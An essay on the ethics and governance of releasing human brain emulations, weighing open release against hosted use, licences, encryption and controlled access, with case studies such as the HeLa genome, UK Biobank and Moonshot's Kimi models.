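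The story's title alludes to Forsén's photograph. Its author, qntm, didn't mean it mainly as a prediction about brain scans. *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), a discussion on MetaFilter, links to a later piece in which qntm argued that "Lena" isn't about uploading. Several commenters in the discussion connected the story with exploitation and cruelty that already exist, and one called the uploading far-fetched but not the inhumanity.

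The court rulings in the story have a real parallel. In 1990 the California Supreme Court held that John Moore, a leukaemia patient, did not own the cells that his doctors had turned into a patented cell line, but it let him sue them for not telling him about their commercial interest. A similar ruling on a brain scan would let an original claim money for a broken promise but not get the scan back.

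### Experiments that only copies allow

Scientists would have good reason to want an open mind file, because psychology has had trouble repeating its results. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies, and only 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. Two laboratories with the same mind file, simulator and inputs could repeat an experiment exactly. They would have to isolate the emulation from outside events and draw any random numbers from the same list, conditions that Adrian Kent sets in *Replication Ethics*. They would also have to make thousands of processors add numbers in the same order, since the order affects rounding.

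Repeating an experiment exactly on the same emulation can expose fraud and programming mistakes, but it can't show that the result holds for anyone else. The repeat produces no new data about people, so laboratories could often avoid it by publishing a recording of the first run. Anyone who doubted the recording could check it by rerunning a short part of the experiment.

Restarting the same person under different conditions would be scientifically more valuable. A medical trial compares people who took a drug with other people who didn't, because nobody can both take it and not take it. With two copies of Alice, a researcher could calculate

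effect on Alice = Alice's result with the drug − Alice's result without it

Two copies of an emulation start with the same genes and life history, so if researchers gave a simulated drug to only one, any difference between them would come from the drug or from randomness in the simulator. Researchers could also silence a small group of neurons for an hour, ask the emulated person what had changed, and then restore the neurons. They could test thousands of versions of a depression treatment this way before any biological patient tried one.

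Researchers could use the same methods to get around a refusal. Suppose each way of asking Alice to join a painful experiment has a 5% chance of persuading her. If a researcher tries 60 different approaches, restarting her before each one, the chance of at least one "yes" is about 95%. The copy that agrees remembers being asked only once, and the recording of her agreement looks genuine.

Hanson noted that investors would look for capable people with "extreme and pliable values", and that experimenters could change values faster by combining drugs or even torture with reruns from identical starting points. He didn't recommend this, but thought somebody would probably do it if it worked. Open release would let many groups build on one another's edits. One laboratory might try a thousand small changes and publish the version that objected least. Others would download it for convenience, and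 some would edit it further. After several rounds, the most popular version might hardly complain, even if it were suffering.

*Uploading Brain into Computer* asks whether it would be ethical to terminate an emulation that stopped working on a project because it no longer saw the value in it. Anyone with the saved file could avoid the question by restoring the emulation to a state from before its doubts began.

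### A science of one person

Copying an emulation would be far cheaper than scanning another person, and Kent points out that engineers would only have to make a given emulation run efficiently once. Laboratories would therefore have a strong reason to use the same free file, and each study would make that file more useful for later studies.

Researchers who experiment on many copies of one person could learn a great deal about that person and mistake it for knowledge about people in general. Suppose a drug lowers anxiety by ten points on average, with a standard deviation of eight points across individuals. A laboratory runs 10,000 copies of Alice with slightly different random inputs and finds that the drug lowers her anxiety by exactly two points. Because every copy is of Alice, the laboratory learns almost nothing more about the drug's effect on the average person than it would from a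 trial with one participant.

Memory research has had a mild version of this problem. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, and psychologists studied him until his death in 2008. Brain scans showed that the surgeon had removed less of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, than he had reported. A study of Molaison's brain after his death found previously unknown damage in a frontal area. The field recovered easily because researchers could compare Molaison with other patients, but a mistake about the only emulated person would be harder to correct.

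The first person to have their emulation published would probably be unusual, because few people would agree to let strangers run their mind forever. The volunteer might be dying, devoted to the technology, or both. Psychology already relies on a narrow sample. In 2010 Joseph Henrich and his colleagues reported that 96% of participants in studies in leading journals came from Western industrialised countries with 12% of the world's population. A published emulation could narrow the sample to one person. Publishing emulations of a hundred varied people would make the science better, but it would also expose all of them to everyone with a copy.

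### Treating an emulation like its original

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed a principle of analogy, under which researchers should assume that an emulated animal "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge) and give it the same protection. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. Sandberg doubted that people would agree on whether software can suffer, so he preferred caution. Researchers could give an emulated animal virtual painkillers or leave out its pain system.

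Under Sandberg's principle, an emulation deserves no more care than the biological animal would. The fly in a video game isn't a faithful emulation, and even if it were, it would need little care. An emulated mouse would need much more protection than current law gives it. The European Union's rules on animal experiments cover live vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, so they don't apply to programs. Some scientists hope to replace laboratory animals with emulations, but under the principle this would reduce suffering only if the emulations felt less pain.

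He told Live Science that "a human brain emulation that is suffering is as bad as a human suffering". Early scans might be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations that their makers would have a duty to look after. MercatorNet quotes his argument that it would be wrong to pull the plug on an emulation if it would be wrong to do so to its biological counterpart. There could then be many emulated "patients" in need of care, and he was unsure whether their makers could put them in storage while trying to produce a better version. If the makers had already published a flawed file, every holder who started it would create another patient. The makers could offer a corrected file, but they couldn't make anyone switch to it or look after the copies already running.

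Sandberg suggests that an emulation who dies and is restored from a backup has suffered a partial death, losing only the memories made since the save. He leaves open whether an emulation who can be restored this way may volunteer for a lethal experiment. *Can software suffer?* (2014), his publisher's summary of the paper, also lists the question of what happens if somebody "kills" one version and leaves others running. According to Gizmodo, he has also raised the possibility that emulations have a right to live in real time. A holder with too few computers might run a copy at a thousandth of normal speed, and the copy's friends would grow old in what felt to the copy like a month.

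Other thinkers doubt that an emulation deserves the same treatment as its original. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explores the idea that human choices might depend on quantum states that nobody can copy. If so, a copyable program could differ morally from a biological person even if it behaved identically, and people could decide how to treat it without first settling whether it was conscious. Deleting one of many copies might then be less serious, but the argument gives little reason to think the same of torturing one.

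Sandberg thinks the philosophical argument will advance only when people can ask a human emulation whether it is conscious and in pain. Its answers would be useful evidence if it were close to its original. But if laboratories had spent years circulating the versions that complained least, a calm answer would be very weak evidence that the emulation was not in pain.

### Does an identical rerun count again?

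If 10,000 laboratories rerun the same experiment, with the same ten minutes of distress, they may have caused ten minutes of suffering or about 69 days of it, depending on whether brains in identical states have separate experiences. In a 2006 paper on the quantity of experience, Bostrom used the name Duplication for the view that they do, and Unification for the view that they share one experience. If Unification is true, a laboratory could download a painful experiment that another had already run and repeat it without adding any pain.

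Bostrom thought this consequence was a good reason to reject Unification. Torturing someone doesn't become acceptable because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists somewhere else. He also pointed out that the universe may be infinite, in which case every possible brain state probably occurs somewhere. If Unification were also true, nobody could cause any pain, because all possible pains would already exist.

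Kent is less sure. He imagines that Alice, who is 21 and terminally ill, has her brain scanned just in time, so her emulation can live out a good life in a sealed simulated world. He asks whether running that same life a billion times is as worthwhile as giving a billion different people one life each, and describes two intuitions that it isn't. The first, "replication futility", is that the repeats add nothing. The second, "replication inferiority", is only that they are worth less than different lives would be. He also thinks that tiny differences between the repeats, such as a pixel of slightly different colour, shouldn't matter much.

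His example concerns good lives, and suffering may not work the same way. Someone might think that a second identical happy life adds nothing new to the universe but that a second identical torture is still another torture. One argument for futility would apply to both, though. Kent suggests that if consciousness depends only on how information is processed, all the runs might amount to a single experience. He adds that it is hard even to count how many times a computer is running a program, since one could mentally split every wire in two and count two computers.

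Bostrom's answer to that puzzle was that drawing an imaginary line down a wire does not create a second computer, because if one side were blocked, current would cross to the other. Once insulation separates the halves, each could carry a different signal, so there are two computers. On his account, a data centre operator who ran an emulation on two separate machines to catch errors would double any suffering, but could avoid this by duplicating each small component and rejoining the outputs at every step.

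Duplication seems the better view of suffering, mainly because so much would be excusable under the alternative. But even if a laboratory gives Duplication only a 10% chance of being true, the 10,000 reruns cause an expected seven days of distress rather than ten minutes, which is reason enough to be careful. Most reruns worth doing would also differ from one another, because researchers would be changing something to see what happened. Once the copies have noticeably different experiences, the case for counting them as one is much weaker.

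### Finding abuse and stopping it

Outsiders with access to a mind file could check whether its makers had damaged it, removed its ability to refuse or concealed signs of distress. A company that held the only copy could do all of this in private. This is a reason to favor openness for the person's own sake, and it is strongest when the first team to make the emulation is also the most likely to abuse it.

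Open release would make the publisher easier to check, but it would also create thousands of other holders whom nobody was checking. Inspecting the public file would reveal nothing about the copies they were running. Hanson observed that someone could torture an emulation without leaving direct physical evidence. The victim's memories might be the only record, and the user could erase those by deleting the copy.

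Exposing abuse also helps only if somebody can then stop it. From 1932 the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, withholding treatment and publishing results in medical journals for decades. Publication didn't protect the men. The study ended in 1972, after a former employee, Peter Buxtun, took the story to the press. Once the public was angry, the government could end the study because its own agency was running it. If an emulation were openly released, anyone could download it and experiment on it, so closing one study would not protect the other copies.

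*Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), by the philosopher Bartek Chomanski, argues that concerns about emulations' vulnerability are more a matter of designing institutions than of individual ethics. If only a few large sites could run an emulation at first after a release, a government could inspect them and require their owners to report what they were running. Once computing is much cheaper, there could be far too many sites to inspect. Inspectors can examine a mind file even if it is unpublished. Publication is therefore a poor way to get oversight for the person emulated, unless the holder is abusive and no court or inspector can reach them.

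### What neural-data law covers

Laws on brain data mostly deal with headbands and implants that record activity in a living person's brain. In 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws, and both define it as information from measuring the activity of someone's nervous system. A map made by slicing a dead brain records structure, so it would probably fall outside both definitions. California's privacy law also exempts information that people have lawfully made public themselves, which could leave the person emulated with even less protection if they had agreed to open release.

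UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. UNESCO's guide to it defines neural data broadly enough to include the structure of the nervous system, so a brain scan would appear to qualify. UNESCO asks governments to require explicit opt-in, or some other legal basis, before anyone collects, processes, modifies or shares such data, except in life-threatening emergencies. It also asks them to stop employers from passing on workers' neural data without permission, and calls for uniform cybersecurity standards. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes that the Recommendation covers a technology from design to disposal.

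These rules could help the original person before publication. However, the protections in UNESCO's guide are for people whose nervous systems a device measures or influences. The guide doesn't mention emulations or copies, so it doesn't address whether a running copy has rights of its own. The Recommendation also isn't binding. Global Issues' *Mind over machine* (2025) describes it as guidance that can form the basis of national policies.

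The European Union's data protection regulation is stronger, but it doesn't apply to the dead, for whom member states may make their own rules. If scanning killed the original, the regulation's protection would end before the emulation began to run. American rules for federally funded research define a human subject as a living individual, so they probably wouldn't cover the emulation either, unless regulators decided it was alive.

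Chile went further than most countries in 2021, when it amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells brain-reading headsets, to delete the data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator. Girardi knew which company had his data, but a person whose mind file had been published would have to find everyone who held a copy before asking a court to order its deletion.

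## Arrangements between full release and secrecy

A team can let outsiders use its work without releasing the emulated person to everyone. It can publish only its methods, or let others use the emulation under conditions and keep the power to revoke their access. Biologists and AI companies have tried most of these compromises, and some have failed publicly.

### Publishing tools, and publishing late

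The simplest compromise is to release the simulator, the chip designs and the translation method but no mind file. Other laboratories could then use the methods, but nobody could download an emulated person to put to work or abuse.

This protection fails if the published parts can be combined to emulate a person. Once the translation method is public, a map of someone's brain could become something close to a mind file. A team that intends to publish its method should therefore keep all its human maps private, including those made years earlier, when they look like ordinary anatomical data.

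Releasing tools can also expose private data. UK Biobank (2026), which holds health data on 500,000 British volunteers, found that researchers who posted their analysis code online sometimes posted participants' records with it. Its oversight committee also warned that an AI model trained on such records might later reproduce them. A translation method tuned on one volunteer's brain might likewise reproduce that person's data, so the team should publish a version trained on animals or on tissue from many people.

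Delaying release works when the need for secrecy is temporary. A few months can be enough to repair a security flaw or finish a safety test. But a mind file becomes easier to abuse as computing gets cheaper, so waiting helps only if people use the time to secure their computers, pass laws or reach an agreement with those who have a stake in the release.

### The HeLa genome

In 1951 doctors in Baltimore took a sample of Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumour without asking her. She died that year, aged 31, but laboratories around the world still grow the cells, known as HeLa. *A New Chapter for the Lacks Family* (Hudson, 2013) counts 74,000 publications that cite them. A medical journal named Lacks as the source of the cells in 1971, so anyone who published their genome would be publishing facts about a known family.

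On 11 March 2013, a team at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory described the genome of Henrietta Lacks's cells in a journal and put the sequence online, according to Greely and Cho (2013) in *The Henrietta Lacks legacy grows*. The team broke no law, but it hadn't asked the family. The laboratory claimed in a press release that the data revealed nothing about Lacks or her descendants. "Nice lie EMBL!" the geneticist Yaniv Erlich replied on Twitter. Another scientist tested the claim by uploading the genome to a public website that interprets DNA. Within minutes the site produced a report full of personal information about Lacks and her family, as her biographer Rebecca Skloot described in The Bend Bulletin's *The true legacy of Henrietta Lacks* (2013). Akyüz, Goisauf and colleagues (2023), in *Post-identifiability in changing sociotechnological genomic data environments*, record that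 the laboratory later deleted the claim and conceded that predictions about Lacks and her descendants were possible.

The team apologised and took the sequence down about a week after publishing it. At least 15 people had already downloaded it. The article stayed online without its data. *HeLa Cell Sequela* (2013), the journal's editorial, called this incompatible with the editors' goals as scientists and publishers. A second team, with NIH funding, had a similar paper ready at *Nature* and agreed to hold it back.

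NIH officials then met the family three times. *Biospecimen policy* (Hudson and Collins, 2013) lists the options they discussed: let anyone use the sequence, make researchers apply for it, or withhold it from everybody. The family unanimously chose to require applications, and the agreement took effect that August, less than five months after the withdrawal. Researchers may use the sequence only for biomedical work. They must disclose any commercial plans, thank Lacks and her family in print, and not contact her relatives. NIH's *HeLa Genome Data Use Agreement* (2013) also forbids them to sell the data or pass it on. Access lasts a year. Researchers must then destroy their copies, except for the minimum needed to support published results, which must be encrypted.

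The Lacks family held two of the review group's original six seats and three of eight by December 2024, but the group only advises the NIH director, who decides. *HeLa Genome Data Access Working Group Report Findings to the ACD* (Graham and Jorgenson, 2024) lists 98 requests in eleven years. The director had approved 91 and refused one, NIH staff had turned away five incomplete applications, and one was pending. About nine requests a year is very few for such a widely used cell line. Perhaps most HeLa researchers don't need the whole sequence, or perhaps the paperwork discourages them from applying.

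The agreement gave the family a say and some recognition, and it kept the assembled genome from people who were merely curious, but it couldn't make the genome secret. Apart from the 15 downloads, public databases already held about 1,300 gigabytes of HeLa data, and Hudson and Collins admitted that someone could piece together a reasonable version from it. Any laboratory with the cells and a sequencing machine can also sequence the genome again. NIH's *Update to HeLa Cell Whole Genome Sequence Data Submission and Access* requires only NIH-supported researchers to deposit new sequences. Others can post theirs wherever they like, which is why Greely and Cho judged the agreement not completely enforceable.

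Controlled access should protect an emulated person better than it protected the Lacks family. Labs all over the world have HeLa cells and can sequence the genome again, but if scanning destroys the original brain, nobody can recreate the mind file without the team's data. But the controls would have to be in place before anyone downloads the file.

### Reviewing people and running their experiments

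A review board judges an application but can't see who later uses the data. UK Biobank has approved researchers since 2012 and at first let them download the data they needed. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download it, and around 700 have never confirmed that they deleted it when their projects ended.

In 2024 UK Biobank began requiring most researchers to work on its own platform, where they could analyse the records but take away only their results. The equivalent for an emulation is hosted use, in which a scientist sends in an experiment, the host runs it, and the mind file never leaves. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned that somebody was selling participants' records on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank found three listings. In two cases, an unregistered person had logged in through a registered researcher's account. The sellers had apparently altered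 the records to pass as results, and the platform did not check what was leaving. Checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, but much of its account depends on what the hospitals involved chose to tell it.

A host could make a mind file harder to smuggle out by limiting each experiment to a few gigabytes of results. The file would probably fill several petabytes, so each experiment could release only about a millionth of it. A dishonest user could still do harm within that limit by questioning the emulation about other people's secrets, or by collecting enough of its answers to train an imitation.

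Hosting also protects the emulation in ways that a download cannot. The host can record every restart, so there would be a record if a researcher asked the same question sixty times, restarting the emulation each time, and reported only the "yes". The host can also stop an experiment partway through. These protections depend on the host's honesty, so outside inspectors need access to the logs and to the emulation itself.

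Access through a host would be scarce and subject to delays. When UK Biobank closed its platform after the leak, it had to notify 28,582 researchers. If that many people shared one emulation running around the clock, each would get about 18 minutes a year. The closure also interrupted analyses and threatened students' thesis deadlines. If an emulation's host closed as suddenly, it would be pausing a person, possibly for months.

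Controlled access also burdens the institutions that receive data. Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025) told the university's researchers that they had temporarily lost access to NIH's controlled databases, including the one that holds the HeLa genome, while the university worked to meet new security standards with 110 controls. Such requirements may keep a small laboratory in a poor country from ever applying, though a big university can eventually meet them.

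### Licences

A licence lets people download the file but forbids some uses. It can only give the owner grounds to sue, so it works on people whom the owner can find and who have something to lose. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, put an easily enforced condition on an earlier model. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* reports that businesses with more than $20 million in monthly revenue or 100 million monthly users must display the model's name. Firms of that size would struggle to hide which model they use, whereas someone tormenting a copy of an emulation in a rented data centre could go unnoticed.

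The legal basis for these restrictions is also uncertain. A licence usually rests on copyright, and American copyright doesn't cover facts, which may be all that a mechanical recording of a brain contains. A contract would bind the people who signed it, but not necessarily a stranger who got the file from one of them. A ban on commercial use might stop most businesses from using a published emulation, but it would do little to prevent cruelty to it, because cruelty is rarely commercial.

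### Computing on a locked file

Encryption could in principle let a host run a mind it can't read. In fully homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates on scrambled data and produces a scrambled answer that only the key holder can unlock. A thief who copied the machine's memory would get nothing usable.

The present cost rules this out for emulation. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran a small language model on an encrypted input of 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph. It took 366 seconds on one H100 chip, down from 1,652 with an earlier method. Without encryption, the same chip would need about a hundredth of a second, by a rough count of the operations involved, so

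slowdown ≈ 366 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 37,000

At that rate, hardware that could otherwise run an emulation at human speed would need about ten hours to simulate one second of the emulation's life and about a century to simulate one day.

Even that is optimistic. Fan and colleagues encrypted only the user's input and left the model readable, whereas here the model is the person who needs protecting. Their scheme can only add and multiply, so it has to approximate every other operation, including the check for whether a neuron's voltage has crossed its firing threshold. An ordinary simulator can save work by skipping silent neurons, but a host that can't see which neurons are silent has to calculate them all. Adding chips may not help much. *TurboFHE* (2026) found that an earlier system ran more slowly on eight linked graphics cards than on four, because the links couldn't transfer data fast enough.

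Encrypting an emulation while it runs would hide the person from inspectors as well as thieves. Whoever held the key could run any experiment, and the data centre's staff would see only meaningless numbers. For now the practical use of encryption is storage, since ordinary encryption needs very little computation to protect a file that nobody is running.

### Taking out the dangerous part

Moonshot instead tried to remove an ability before publishing the whole system. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026, the company found material about cyberattacks in the later stages of training. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* describes how the company removed this from both the text and the practice tasks but kept general programming. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5%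 for a similar version trained without these precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

The removal lowered the score by about a tenth, but the model still did better than its predecessor. A system that programs well can presumably infer much of the rest.

The nearest equivalent for a mind is to scan somebody who never learned the dangerous skill, such as a gardener instead of a virologist. But a clever gardener, like Moonshot's model, would still have the general abilities, and anyone with the file could have a copy study virology textbooks for several years.

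Deleting knowledge after the scan would be much harder. In 2009 Jin-Hee Han, Sheena Josselyn and their colleagues in Toronto erased a learned fear in mice by killing a small set of neurons that had helped to store it. But that was one recent memory, in animals whose training the researchers had controlled. A virologist's expertise comes from decades of reading and practice, and probably shares neurons with many other memories and skills. The team could disable learning altogether, which would be more effective but much crueller. The team would also need the emulation's agreement, and could reasonably doubt that the person who woke up afterwards was the same one who had agreed.

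### One volunteer

Suppose a consortium of universities in several countries has a working emulation of a nurse. She was dying, and before the scan she agreed to let the consortium use her emulation for medical research. The table shows which arrangement the arguments about security, access and consent support for each thing the consortium holds.

| Part | Security | Access | Consent | Best arrangement |
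|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of her brain | Withhold if the translation method is public | Let anatomists study it | Withhold | Hosted use |
| Translation method | Delay while others test it | Publish, so that others can choose whom to scan | Publish if it contains none of her data | Short delay, then open release |
| Rules for how synapses change | Withhold from AI developers | Publish | Share with anyone emulating a person | Review of applicants |
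| Simulator | Publish, so that outsiders can find flaws | Publish | Publish, so that she isn't tied to one host | Open release |
| Chip design | Little effect while few factories can make it | Publish | No objection | Open release |
| Simulated body | Little effect | Publish | Keep her own body private | Release a generic body |
| Mind file | Withhold while thieves can take over computers | Let outsiders check and study it | Only with her continuing agreement | Hosted use, with encrypted backups |
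| News of success | May start a race | Announce | Leave out her name if she wishes | Announce, with evidence |

Security concerns favor withholding the translation method, while concerns about access favor publishing it. A hostile government could use the method to emulate a loyal officer, but few other groups could afford the scan. Delaying publication by some months for outside testing seems a fair compromise, but a ten-year delay would leave one consortium deciding who gets emulated.

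The rules for how synapses change are more awkward to withhold, because keeping them from AI developers could also keep them from emulation teams. A team that had the rest of the method but lacked these rules might go ahead anyway and produce people who could not form new memories. A review board could give the rules to teams that had a scan and a credible plan for looking after the emulated person. The board would have to accept that some of the rules would eventually leak.

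With the mind file, the conflict is between keeping the nurse safe from strangers and keeping her safe from the consortium. Security favours very few copies, while a person who exists in only one place can be deleted by whoever controls it. Encrypted backups in different countries would help if the consortium split the key among five trustees, so that any three could unlock the file together. If each trustee had an independent 5% chance of turning dishonest, the chance that three or more would do so is

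10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.1%

compared with 5% for a single keyholder. The trustees wouldn't be independent if they all lived under one government.

The nurse's consent before the scan is enough to start the study, but after that researchers have to ask the emulation. A minority of seats on an advisory panel, like the Lacks family's, would not be enough for someone who has to live through the experiments. The emulation should have a veto, and researchers should make one request per experiment and record every refusal. She should also be able to withdraw from the study entirely. UK Biobank had confirmed 158 withdrawals by late May 2026 with little effect on its data, but this study has only one participant, and a consortium shouldn't scan anyone unless it can accept the risk that she will end the study by withdrawing.

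The host would also have to refuse questions about her former patients, even if she were willing to answer.

### Rules across borders

No court or agency has authority everywhere someone could run an emulation. NIH enforces the HeLa terms by controlling money and access, which works on researchers who want more of either. UK Biobank has contracts, and it banned the institutions it held responsible for the Xianyu listings. It also hired a Chinese law firm and, on 20 April 2026, asked the British government for help. By the next morning the listings it had reported were gone, although a few new ones had appeared. They were removed because Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, and the British and Chinese governments were willing to cooperate. They might not be as willing if the stolen file could do the work of an intelligence analyst.

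The consortium could require every institution to accept private arbitration before using the emulation. More than 170 countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, under which their courts generally enforce foreign arbitration awards. A university would take that seriously because it has property and a reputation to lose, but someone who stole the emulation wouldn't, and a state could ignore an award.

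Governments might restrict emulations as they restrict weapons. In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware, The Indian Express reported. Such rules can stop a company from sending a file abroad, but they don't apply to copies already there.

A government could also break the rules by seizing the host's machines while the emulation was running. Splitting the backup key would not help then, because the working copy would be unencrypted in memory. The consortium's best precaution is to choose the host country carefully and station inspectors from the other members permanently in the building. If the file escaped anyway, the member governments would have to rely on inspecting the sites able to run it.
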